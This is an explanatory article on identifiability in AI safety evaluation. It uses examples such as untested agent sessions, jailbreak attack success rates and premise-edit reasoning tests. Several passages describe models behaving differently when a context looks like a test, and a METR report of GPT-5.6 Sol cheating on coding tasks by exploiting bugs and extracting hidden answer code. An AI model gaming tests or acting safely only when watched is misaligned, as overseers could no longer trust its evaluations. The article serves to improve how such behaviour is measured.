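# Checking whether an AI safety metric is identifiable before collecting data

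## Identifiability and estimation error

A quantity is identifiable under a study plan if unlimited, noise-free data of the kind the study will collect, together with its stated assumptions, would fix the quantity at a single value. The idea comes from econometrics and statistics and applies equally to AI safety evaluations. In a typical evaluation, a developer or outside tester runs an AI system on a set of inputs, a grader (a person, a program or another language model) labels each output as harmful or not, and the tester reports a rate.

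That rate can mislead for two unrelated reasons. First, the sample may be so small that chance pushes the figure up or down. This is estimation error, and more data shrinks it. Second, the tester may be collecting a kind of data that can't settle the question, however much of it they gather. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for estimation error, which is a good reason to check for the second problem before spending money on tests.

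### An assistant with an untested 5%

Suppose a company wants to publish the share of its assistant's sessions that contain a harmful output. Chats make up 95% of sessions. The other 5% are long agent sessions, in which the assistant works through a task by itself, running code and using websites. The company tests only chats. For simplicity, assume that the tested chats are a random sample of real ones, that the grader makes no mistakes, and that the company knows the 95/5 split exactly from its usage counts.

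Write *c* for the harmful share among chats and *a* for the harmful share among agent sessions. The overall rate is then

r = 0.95c + 0.05a.

Suppose the chat tests give an estimate of 0.2% for *c*, so chats contribute 0.19 percentage points to the overall rate. The tests give no information about *a*, which could be anything from 0 to 100%, so agent sessions contribute between 0 and 5 points. The overall rate is therefore between 0.19% and 5.19%, and the upper bound is about 27 times the lower.

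Now let the company buy more chat tests. The standard error of the tested rate (the typical size of its chance error) is √(c(1−c)/n) for *n* tests:

| Chat sessions tested | Standard error of the tested rate | Possible overall rate if c = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 points | 0.19% to 5.19% |
| 10,000 | 0.045 points | 0.19% to 5.19% |
| 100,000 | 0.014 points | 0.19% to 5.19% |

Running a hundred times as many tests cuts the standard error to a tenth but doesn't change the 5-point range, because all of that range's width comes from *a*. At 100,000 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the chat rate is about 0.17% to 0.23%. This interval is valid for chats, but it would be badly misleading if applied to the assistant as a whole.

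If the company graded 300 agent sessions, drawn at random, and found nothing harmful, the usual 95% upper limit on *a* would be about 1%. The agent sessions' possible contribution would then fall from 5 points to roughly 0.05, a reduction the company could not get from 99,000 extra tests of other sessions.

This distinction already appears in writing on AI evaluation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three requirements for inferring deployment behaviour from a test: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness beyond the specific inputs tested. The company with 100,000 chats easily meets the first requirement for chats, but it fails the second because those chats don't represent deployment.

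### The terms

The *target quantity*, which statisticians call the estimand, is the exact quantity a safety claim is about, defined independently of how it will be measured. Here it is *r*. The *planned data* are everything the study will record and the conditions under which it will be recorded. Here they are graded outputs from randomly drawn chats, plus the usage split. An *estimator* is a rule for turning data into a number, such as dividing harmful chats by tested chats, and an *estimate* is the result, such as 0.2%. *Estimation error* is the gap between an estimate and the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give.

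The remaining definitions need the notion of a possible world, meaning a full description of how the system behaves and how the data come about. Two worlds are *observationally equivalent* if they would produce the same distribution of planned data, so that every possible dataset is exactly as probable in one as in the other. The target quantity is *identifiable* if, for any two worlds A and B that the stated assumptions allow,

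same distribution of planned data in A and B ⟹ same target quantity in A and B.

A pair of worlds that breaks this rule is a *collision*. The word follows the textbook chapter *Identification*, which describes causal models with different answers that "collide" into one observable distribution. In the chapter's example, every subject in both worlds takes a treatment and has an outcome of 1. Without treatment, the outcome would have been 0 in one world and −1 in the other. The treatment effect is therefore 1 in the first world and 2 in the second, although the records are identical.

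The following two worlds form a collision in the running example. In world A, 0.2% of chats and no agent sessions are harmful, so the overall rate is 0.19%. World B has the same rate of harmful chats, but one agent session in ten is also harmful, so the overall rate is 0.69%. The chat tests cannot distinguish the two worlds. One such pair is enough to prove that the plan does not identify the overall rate. The *identified interval* is the range of values that the target quantity could still take with unlimited data from the plan, which here is 0.19% to 5.19%.

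Identifiability depends on which worlds the stated assumptions allow. If the company assumes that agent sessions are exactly as safe as chats, world B is ruled out, the overall rate equals the chat rate, and the plan identifies it as 0.2%. If the company assumes only that agent sessions are at most ten times as likely to be harmful as chats, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.19% to 0.29%. A company that reports 0.2% for its whole assistant has therefore made the first assumption, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

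Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a review of how researchers evaluate causal machine learning, warn that methods which fit causal models to data still converge on an estimate when the conditions for identification fail. The output does not show whether those conditions hold. They also warn that a proof of identifiability does not show that anyone can estimate the quantity in practice. A quantity is *estimable* only if it is identifiable and a sample of realistic size would recover it to a useful accuracy.

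Collisions can also happen when the tester covers every condition but discards a necessary part of the record. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives an example about models that behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Its target quantity, the Evaluation Differential, is the value of a behavioural measure in test-like contexts minus its value in deployment-like contexts. Suppose the evaluation draws half its contexts from each kind and reports only the average. A model that shows the behaviour every time in test-like contexts and never in deployment-like ones would average 0.5, and so would a model that shows it half the time in both. The Evaluation Differential is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second, but averaging more runs will never separate them. Storing the type of context next to each score would, and this takes almost no extra work if the tester knows which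 context was which.

### Why no estimator can get round a collision

A cleverer analysis can't succeed where simple division fails. To prove this, let worlds A and B be observationally equivalent, with target quantities *t*ᴬ and *t*ᴮ a distance *d* > 0 apart.

1. An estimator works only from the data, so its output has the same distribution in A as in B.
2. No output can be closer than *d*/2 to both *t*ᴬ and *t*ᴮ, so the probabilities of landing that close to each add up to at most 1.
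3. Hence in at least one of the two worlds the estimator misses by *d*/2 or more at least half the time.

The argument doesn't depend on sample size, so the result holds however much data is collected. In the running example, the overall rate is 0.19% in one extreme world and 5.19% in the other. Any estimator, no matter how many chats it uses, will be off by 2.5 points or more at least half the time in at least one of these worlds. It can still be accurate in the other, as a rule that always outputs 0.19% is in the first world.

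Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove the same thing in a slightly different form. They show that no sequence of estimators can be consistent in both worlds, where "consistent" means approaching the true value as the data grow. They argue that more computing power, a more complex model or a more capable AI analyst doesn't help, because all of them work from the same data. The remedies they list are new information about the design, stronger assumptions, outside evidence, a different target, or a report of the whole set of values still possible.

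Bayesian methods, which update prior probabilities using data, can't distinguish the two worlds either. Any given dataset has the same probability in both worlds, so the study leaves the odds between them unchanged. The analysis will still return a single best guess, but any basis it gives for choosing between A and B comes from the prior.

### Why the check needs no data

The definition of identifiability compares worlds using only what a written plan already contains: the target quantity, the test conditions, what the tester will record, and the assumptions. Anyone could have written r = 0.95c + 0.05a, noticed that *a* has no counterpart in the planned data, and worked out the 5-point width before the company ran any chats. Lewbel (2018) states in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the many meanings of identification in econometrics, that the study of identification logically precedes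 estimation, inference and testing.

In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) carried out such a check for a test of reasoning in language models. They wanted to measure whether a model changes its answer when an edit to the premises changes the correct answer, and keeps it when an edit does not, regardless of how the tester labels the options or reads off the choice. They wrote down seven simple response policies, only one of which has this property. All seven give identical responses to the original, unedited questions, including one that sticks to its first answer whatever happens to the premises. A plan that records only those responses therefore cannot distinguish the ideal policy from the other six. The researchers found this by enumeration, without querying a model.

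The two quantities also differed in real models, not just in the invented policies. Across the two instruction-tuned models studied, accuracy on the original questions was 0.620, while the share of cases with the right response to edits was 0.324. Passing the structural check rules out a problem only for the seven policies on the list, and a real model may follow a policy that is not on it.

The check needs no data except when whether a plan identifies its target depends on a number that isn't yet known. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, noticed this in a model of a crop market, where rainfall can be used to identify the demand curve only if it affects supply. A statistical test on the data can settle whether it does, but reasoning from the model alone can't. In such a case the advance check ends with a condition ("identifiable if rain affects supply"),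 and the plan should include a test of that condition. The textbook chapter's statement that identifying assumptions are always untestable is therefore a little too strong, though it holds for the company's assumption about *a*, which no amount of chat data can test.

### Where the idea comes from

The crop market is a case of the field's oldest example, in which economists wanted to learn demand and supply curves from records of prices and quantities. Each record is a point where the two curves cross. Lewbel credits Philip Wright with first recognising the difficulty, in 1915, when he saw that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. Wright solved the problem in an appendix to his 1928 book by using instrumental variables, which are outside factors that move one curve but not the other. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic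 graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) describes that appendix as far ahead of anything else of its time on causal inference.

Koopmans formalized the problem by imagining a prankster who knows the true demand and supply equations. The prankster adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and presents the sum as the demand equation. He makes a fake supply equation the same way, with weights of two-fifths and three-fifths. If quantity falls by 1 for each unit of price along the true demand curve and rises by 1 along the true supply curve, the fake curves have slopes of −1/3 and +1/5. These slopes have the right signs, and every data point that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the fake ones, so no number of observations can reveal the substitution. If rainfall affects supply but does not appear in the demand equation, the prankster can no longer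 fake the demand equation, because any blend would include rainfall, but he can still fake the supply equation.

In control theory, Bellman and Åström (1970) asked the same question in *On Structural Identifiability*. They wanted to know how far measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal its internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. A typical failure is a model whose output depends only on the product of two parameters. Parameter values of 2 and 6 then give the same output as 3 and 4, so even unlimited data from perfect instruments couldn't distinguish them.

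The economist Charles Manski made the distinction between the two kinds of error central to his work. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski 1992), studies of identification establish what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size, and studies of statistical inference establish what weaker conclusions a finite sample allows. Manski notes that methodologists had long found this distinction useful. Koopmans, for example, had already separated sampling error from "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject". Manski's larger contribution was to develop the study of identified intervals, which let researchers report a range when they could not identify a single value.

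Manski has since questioned the split himself. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), he observes that identification analysis puts an upper bound on what can be learned from finite samples, but that under Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decisions, a decision rule is evaluated by its results on sample data, without reference to identification. A strict follower of Wald could skip the identifiability check and calculate total error directly. That seems right, but the calculation would have to cover both worlds A and B, so it would still include the *d*/2 floor, in a form that is harder to recognise.

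Judea Pearl extended the definition to causal questions. Poinsot and colleagues describe three levels of these questions: what we passively observe, what effects interventions have, and what would have happened in a particular case had things gone otherwise. A question at a higher level is identifiable from lower-level data if any two causal models that match on everything at the lower level also give the same answer to the question. This matters for AI safety because claims about safeguards are usually causal ("the filter prevents harmful answers"), while usage logs record only what happened with the existing filter.

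### The order of the check

1. State the target quantity exactly: which sessions, which harm, over what period and under what conditions of use.
2. Write down the planned data and the assumptions, then search for a collision. Good places to look are usage logs in which safeguards were not switched on at random, differences between test and deployment, graders that make mistakes, and outcomes that nobody observes.
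3. If there is a collision, work out the identified interval and see whether it is narrow enough for the decision at hand.
4. If the quantity is identifiable, simulate the study with a known answer, confirm that the estimator recovers it, and calculate the sample size.
5. Repair the plan by changing what the study records, where it samples, what it assumes or what it claims. Repeat the search on the new plan and write the result down before data collection starts.

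## Stating the quantity to be reported

The check starts with the claim a company wants to publish, such as "Our assistant rarely produces harmful output." This doesn't yet specify a number, because "harmful" and "rarely" can each mean many things. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers try to elicit harm, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker they assume and how they sample. Changing any of these changes the figure, even if the model stays the same.

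### The parts to fix

The company from the running example, whose assistant handles 95% chats and 5% agent sessions, could settle its claim like this:

| Part | What to settle | One possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, tools, filters on or off | The October release with web and code tools, filter on |
| Inputs and users | Whose sessions, and when | All customer sessions in November, chats and agent sessions |
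| Harmful event | Which outputs count, under whose rules | Any output that breaks the published usage policy |
| Comparison | An older version, a rival, the same system without a safeguard, or nothing | Nothing |
| Repeated attempts | One try, or the worst result of several | A session counts once, however often the user retries |
| Invalid runs | Crashes, timeouts, rule-breaking by the model | A crashed session counts by what it produced before the crash |
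| Averaging | Over messages, sessions or users | Every session has equal weight |

The target quantity is the share of November customer sessions using the October release, with tools and the filter on, in which at least one output breaks the usage policy.

Some of these choices change the figure substantially. Suppose one user has 99 harmless sessions and another has a single harmful one. The harmful share is 1% if the company averages over sessions and 50% if it averages over users. The comparison matters too. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on both acceptable and dangerous systems, its result on a new system doesn't help determine whether that system is acceptable or dangerous.

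A definition can also be exact but useless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Testers could measure the rate of such responses almost perfectly but would learn nothing about safety.

### The estimands framework

Drug regulators already have a standard format for stating the quantity to be reported. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets shared technical requirements for medicines, published it in the guideline *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). The US Food and Drug Administration issued the addendum as guidance for industry, titled *E9(R1) statistical principles for clinical trials* (2021). Trial planners who follow it specify the treatments being compared, the patient population,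 the variable to record for each patient, and the summary that turns those records into one figure for the population.

The planner must also decide how to handle *intercurrent events*, which occur after treatment begins and change what a measurement means or whether it exists, such as a patient taking an extra drug or dying. ICH separates these from missing data. A patient who switches drugs but stays in the trial still provides measurements, and the planner has to decide in advance what they mean. A patient who leaves the trial creates a gap in the data, which the analysis has to deal with. In a model test, a run in which the model breaks the rules is like the patient who switches drugs, and a run whose log the server lost is like the patient who leaves.

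ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, all of which carry over to a model that cheats during a task:

| Strategy | A patient takes extra medication | A model cheats on a task |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the outcome anyway | Accept the final score |
| Composite | Treat the event as part of the outcome, for example as a failure | Score the run as a failure |
| Hypothetical | Ask what would have happened without the medication | Ask whether the model would have solved the task if it couldn't cheat |
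| While on treatment | Use only measurements from before the event | Score only the work done before the cheating |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not need the medication | Study only tasks on which the model would not cheat |

The principal stratum strategy selects patients by what they *would* do under a given treatment, but an analyst can easily make the mistake of selecting them by what they did. Patients who stop taking a new drug often differ from those who stop taking the old one, so comparing the remaining patients mixes the drugs' effects with differences between the groups. The same problem arises if a tester compares two models only on the runs in which each behaved well.

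It is not yet settled how complete the list of events must be. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), from a working group on putting the framework into practice, asks whether planners must name every event they can think of, even very rare ones. It reports a view that the treatment policy strategy can cover unlisted events, while the other strategies require each event to be listed. This matters for tests of AI agents because testers can't list every trick in advance. A broad category with a default rule ("any exploit of the test environment counts as a failure") probably works better than a long list.

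Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted the framework to machine learning. Their version has four parts: the scope (the population of tasks the result should cover), how evaluators obtain and handle the data, the metric, and how they aggregate it. One of their examples compares two small language models on a benchmark of formatting instructions:

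| Mix of questions | Llama's score | Mistral's score |
|---|---|---|
| All easy | 88% | 80% |
| 60% easy, 40% hard | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| 40% easy, 60% hard | 56.8% | 59.0% |
| All hard | 36% | 45% |

The top and bottom rows are the published scores of Llama 2 7b and Mistral 7b instruct v0.1, and the middle rows are weighted averages of them. Which model is better depends on the mix of questions, and the ranking reverses at about 53% easy questions. A benchmark that doesn't state its scope still uses some mix, and that mix determines which model ranks higher. Adding thousands of questions in the same proportions would only make that ranking look more certain.

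ICH disagrees with Binette and Reiter about what to do when the data can't adequately answer the question. ICH wants planners to derive the estimand from the objective, not from the data collection or the method of analysis, although it accepts that they may have to choose another estimand if they can't estimate the first one reliably. Binette and Reiter would include the flaws of the data in the definition of the estimand. In an earlier project, Binette and co-workers evaluated software that groups patents by inventor. Their annotators started from the software's groupings and corrected them, which biased the labels in the software's favour. Binette and Reiter say the project should have defined its estimand as the difference between the software's output and a version of that output with only the sufficiently obvious errors corrected.

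That is honest, and it suited a project that aimed to improve the software. For a safety claim, ICH's order is better. If the company may redefine its target as whatever the study measures, the identifiability check can never fail, and "our assistant" in the press release will still mean something broader than the redefined target.

### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into a large intercurrent-event problem when it tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few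 minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Sol did this more often, as far as METR could detect, than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

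| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

All three figures come from the same set of runs, so they differ because of the rule for counting cheats, not because of sampling error. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts one long task 100 times, with 40 honest solutions, 30 cheats that pass the scoring and 30 failures. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 57% if the tester drops them (40 out of 70) and 70% if they count as successes. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, the standard error of the 40% rate would fall from about 5 points to 0.5, but all three rates would stay the same. Because the horizon is where success crosses 50%, this task is too long for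 the model under the first rule and within its reach under the other two.

METR's figures are subject to sampling error as well as the disagreement about rules. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its task set. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

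In ICH's terms, METR's standard rule is a composite strategy, and counting cheats as successes is a treatment policy strategy. Discarding the cheating runs selects runs by what the model did, which favours tasks where cheating was difficult or unnecessary. None of the three directly answers the hypothetical question of whether Sol could have solved the tasks honestly. In the invented example, the honest success rate could be from 40% to 70% if blocking the cheats left the other 70 runs unchanged.

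The choice should depend on the claim being made. A customer who wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities has less reason to, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut may have been able to do the task properly. Transformer notes that, under the standard rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February. METR judged that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

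### Rates, effects and single cases

Whether Sol would have solved a task honestly is a different kind of question from how often it passed. Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, applied to the company's filter, look like this:

- **A rate under given conditions.** What share of sessions is harmful with the filter on? A random sample of such sessions, correctly graded, answers this.
- **The effect of a change.** How much would the share rise if the company switched the filter off? This needs evidence from sessions where someone switched it off, ideally at random, or assumptions that stand in for that evidence.
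- **The same case under other conditions.** Would this particular session have been harmful without the filter? Even a perfect random trial leaves this open, because each session runs only one way.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the levels to research on why language models refuse requests. Suppose a researcher finds that a model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) predict whether it will refuse. This shows that the activations contain information about refusal, but not that they cause it, because an earlier part of the model might drive both. If the researcher then changes the activations and refusals change, that supports a causal claim for the prompts tested, though not for new kinds of attack. To say which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it wrongly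 answered, the researcher must know how that same run would have gone under a change nobody made. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence for one level does not justify claims at the next, and that published work often makes such claims anyway.

*Risk-based decision making* (Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2023) explains that a medical risk score may rate a patient as low-risk because similar patients in the past received a treatment that lowered their risk. A doctor who withholds treatment because of that score has mistaken risk with treatment for risk without it. Likewise, a low harm rate in sessions with a filter doesn't show that the filter is unnecessary.

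An effect also needs an exact description of both conditions. Luijken and colleagues consider women in labour who start with a vaginal delivery. This could mean that they deliver vaginally whatever happens, that doctors may still perform a caesarean as they usually would, or that doctors follow a fixed rule to operate as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal. The risk is different in each case. Similarly, "without the filter" could mean that staff still step in when they see abuse, or that nobody does, and the plan has to specify which.

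### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is a common figure in red teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave. Many attacks are *jailbreaks*, which rework a forbidden request or change the system's settings to get an answer anyway. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite the metric's name, studies usually report the share of attack *goals* achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A goal might be getting instructions for a phishing website, and a study may allow one attempt at each goal or hundreds.

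If every attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 1%, this gives:

| Attempts per goal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last row matches a published comparison. Huang and co-workers reported in 2023 that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of goals against the model Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for another attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Greedy Coordinate Gradient got one response per goal, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight under each of 49 settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

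They then reran the experiment with 49 responses per goal under each setting. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as randomness increased. More randomness made many goals harder to achieve, but it raised the chance of achieving others from almost zero to a small one, which becomes large over 49 attempts.

A study that makes one attempt at each of many goals cannot identify the best-of-100 rate, the share of goals achieved at least once in 100 attempts, even with unlimited goals. Suppose the average one-attempt success rate is 1%. If every goal has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, then 100 attempts achieve 63% of goals. If 1% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, then 100 attempts achieve 1%. The study would produce the same data in both cases, so the best-of-100 rate could be anywhere between 1% and 63%.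 Repeated attempts at the same goals, with results recorded for each goal, would distinguish the two cases.

Neither one attempt nor 100 is the correct number in general. Someone who can retry for free will retry, whereas someone who loses their account after a few refusals can't. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore define the target through a *threat model* that states what counts as success, which distribution the goals come from, and what resources and information the attacker has. They also want an explicit rule for combining attempts. Two attack success rates are then comparable if both of these conditions hold:

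1. *Conceptual coherence*: comparing the two target quantities would support the claim, even if the testers knew both exactly.
2. *Measurement validity*: each reported rate is a valid measurement of its target.

When a study reports the best of *k* attempts, its attack should at least beat *k* plain repetitions of the original request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues achieved 83% of 160 goals just by sending each request 50 times with highly random sampling. In an earlier study of the same model, the best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so their results are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

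The choice of prompts can also distort the figure. The same 160 requests were supposed to violate large AI providers' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how adult websites' subscriptions work. Without any jailbreak, the models in the earlier study answered between 31% and 52% of the full set. That study also reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. The study's scoring counts answers to the two permitted requests as successful attacks, even though a model should answer them.

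## Searching for two systems the planned data cannot tell apart

Once the target quantity is written down, the most direct way to test a plan is to search systematically for two systems that would produce the same planned data but differ in that quantity. For a small study, a sheet of paper is enough for this search.

1. List what the study will record. Each kind of input under each condition is a *cell*.
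2. List the systems that the tested model might turn out to be, including bad ones that could pass.
3. Write down what each system would do in each cell.
4. Group the systems that give identical results in every planned cell.
5. Look for a group whose members differ in the target quantity. If there is one, the plan doesn't identify the target.

### Three refusers and four cells

Imagine that the company also wants to claim its assistant is *sound*, meaning that it refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones, in tests and in real use alike. A tester can send harmful or benign requests, in a context that looks like a test or one that looks like deployment, which gives four cells. The list of systems has three entries:

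| System | Harmful, test-like | Harmful, deployment-like | Benign, test-like | Benign, deployment-like | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound refuser | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Yes |
| Blanket refuser | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | No |
| Test-only refuser | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers | No |

All three systems behave identically when they get harmful requests in tests. The company could send ten million such requests, see ten million refusals and still not know which of the three it has. These tests would catch an assistant that answers everything, but no such system is on the list. Other plans do better:

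| Planned cells | Systems that look the same | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in tests | All three | 2 |
| Harmful and benign requests in tests | Sound and test-only | 1 |
| Harmful requests in both contexts | Sound and blanket | 1 |
| Harmful requests in deployment-like contexts, plus either benign cell | None | 0 |

An adequate plan needs at least two cells. The sound refuser and the test-only refuser differ only on harmful requests in deployment-like contexts, so the plan must include that cell. The sound refuser and the blanket refuser both refuse there, so the plan also needs either of the two benign cells to distinguish them.

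The data to collect can depend on the claim. If the company claims only that its assistant refuses harmful requests in real use, the blanket refuser also satisfies the claim, so harmful requests in deployment-like contexts are enough.

A collision also limits any rule for deciding whether to release a system. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) considers a rule that can approve a system, hold it back or abstain. If a safe and a harmful system leave identical records, the rule has the same probabilities for both: *p* of approving, *q* of holding back and *r* of abstaining. Approving the harmful system is an error, and so is holding back the safe one. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, at least one of these errors has a probability of (1 − *r*)/2 or more. If *r* is 20%, the rule is wrong at least 40% of the time for one of the two systems.

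Behera and Payal built 272 such pairs in simulation, each consisting of a safe and a harmful future for the same update to an AI agent. In one kind of pair, a new access rule passes every check, but in the harmful future it later harms a small group of users. The audit records matched byte for byte, and all nine decision rules they tried treated both futures alike. The construction guaranteed that result, so their test with the missing observations added is more informative. These observations were harm outcomes for each user group after the update. With 20,000 attempted observations per simulated run, their monitoring method met their standard for a correct decision in all 272 safe futures and all 272 harmful ones. They also tried 18 settings that varied the distance from the permitted harm rate, the size of the affected group and the share of missing outcomes. Only four of these allowed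 reliable decisions within 20,000 observations, which shows that adding the right observations can make a quantity identifiable but still leave too little data to estimate it reliably.

### Seven policies and 36 cells

Luo and colleagues applied the procedure to their test of how language models respond to edited premises. A question in the test might give the premises "every licensed driver has passed a test" and "Ana is a licensed driver", then ask whether Ana has passed a test. The correct answer is "true". A relevant edit replaces the premise about Ana, which changes the answer to "unknown". An irrelevant edit adds that Ben owns a bicycle. A logic program computes the correct answer to each version in advance.

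Each question has three versions: the original, one with a relevant edit and one with an irrelevant edit. The model answers A, B or C, and there are six ways to assign those letters to true, false and unknown. The tester can let the model write its answer or score the three letters by the probability the model gives them. This makes 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 cells. The target property is whether a policy responds correctly in all 36.

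| Policy | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ideal updater | Correct in all 36 cells |
| Inertia | Repeats its original answer after any edit |
| Any-edit reactor | Changes its answer after any edit |
| Fixed letter | Always gives the same letter |
| Letter-code shortcut | Updates correctly under only some of the six letter codes |
| Written-answer failure | Goes wrong when it writes its answer |
| Scored-answer failure | Goes wrong when the tester scores the letters |

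In the published descriptions, the last two policies both fail on written answers, but the reported collisions make sense only if one of them fails on scored answers, as in the table.

The audit relies on a theorem about finite lists of policies. The planned cells identify the target if and only if every two policies on the list with different target values respond differently in at least one cell.

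The earlier result proves one direction, that no estimator can be correct for every policy if there is a collision. Conversely, if there are no collisions, all the policies in a group with identical responses have the same target value. An estimator can then always be correct by finding the group that matches the observed responses and returning its value.

This is a finite case of the definition in *A general theory of identification* (2020), which relates everything that might be true to "what we know" and "what we are trying to learn". Because the list is finite, a computer can check all of it. Only the ideal updater has the target property, so only six pairs matter here, and comparing them takes at most 6 × 36 = 216 steps.

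Luo and colleagues started with one cell and added the others in stages:

| Planned cells | Number of cells | Groups | Policies that collide with the ideal updater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, one letter code, written answer | 1 | 1 | All six |
| Add the relevant edit | 2 | 2 | Any-edit reactor, scored-answer failure, letter-code shortcut |
| Add the irrelevant edit | 3 | 3 | Scored-answer failure, letter-code shortcut |
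| Add scored answers | 6 | 5 | Letter-code shortcut |
| Add the other five letter codes | 36 | 7 | None |

The order of the stages could have made a component look more important than it is, so they also removed each component from the full plan separately. Without relevant edits, 24 cells and three collisions remain, one of them with inertia. Without irrelevant edits, 24 cells also remain, and the plan cannot distinguish the any-edit reactor from the ideal system. Using only one way of reading the answer leaves 18 cells and one collision. Using a single letter code leaves six cells, and the plan does not detect the letter-code shortcut. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four components, only the full one has no collisions.

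### The smallest sufficient plan

The full plan is far larger than it needs to be. For each bad policy, list the cells in which it differs from the ideal updater. A plan works if it includes at least one cell from every list. Mathematicians call such a selection a *hitting set*, and the cheapest plan is the smallest one. For the three refusers, the lists are:

- blanket refuser: {benign in tests, benign in deployment-like contexts}
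- test-only refuser: {harmful in deployment-like contexts}

The smallest hitting set therefore has two cells, and there are two ways to choose it.

Two cells are also enough for the seven reasoning policies, and 26 of the 630 possible pairs work. Each of these pairs combines a written answer after a relevant edit with a scored answer after an irrelevant edit, so all 26 require the same resources even if scoring requires more than writing. No cell is in all 26 pairs, and 25 of the 36 cells are in none.

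Two cells are sufficient, even though all four components are necessary, because each successful pair uses all four. It has both kinds of edit, both ways of reading the answer and a letter code other than the one in the basic plan. Removing a component deletes every cell that could serve the same purpose, whereas the two-cell plan keeps enough of each component.

The two cells' letter codes must also be compatible. In 18 of the pairs, the relevant-edit cell uses one of three codes and the irrelevant-edit cell can use any of the six. In the other eight, the relevant-edit cell uses one of two other codes, and the irrelevant-edit cell can use only four. This is probably because the fixed-letter policy gives the correct letter under those two codes, so the irrelevant-edit cell has to rule out that policy, which it can do only under codes that make the letter wrong.

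### What two real models did

Luo and colleagues tested two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 48 sets of questions in which relevant edits produced every possible change between true, false and unknown equally often. Accuracy was 0.620 (95% confidence interval 0.600 to 0.642), while the rate of correct response to edits was 0.324 (0.304 to 0.345). On 24 new question sets with a different vocabulary, the figures were 0.646 and 0.331.

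Some of this gap is inevitable. For a response to count as correct, the model must answer the original question correctly, give the new answer after the relevant edit and keep its old answer after the irrelevant one. A model that got each of the three right 62% of the time, independently, would get all three right only 0.62³ = 24% of the time. The gap makes accuracy a poor substitute for the other measure, but it doesn't show that the models ignore edits.

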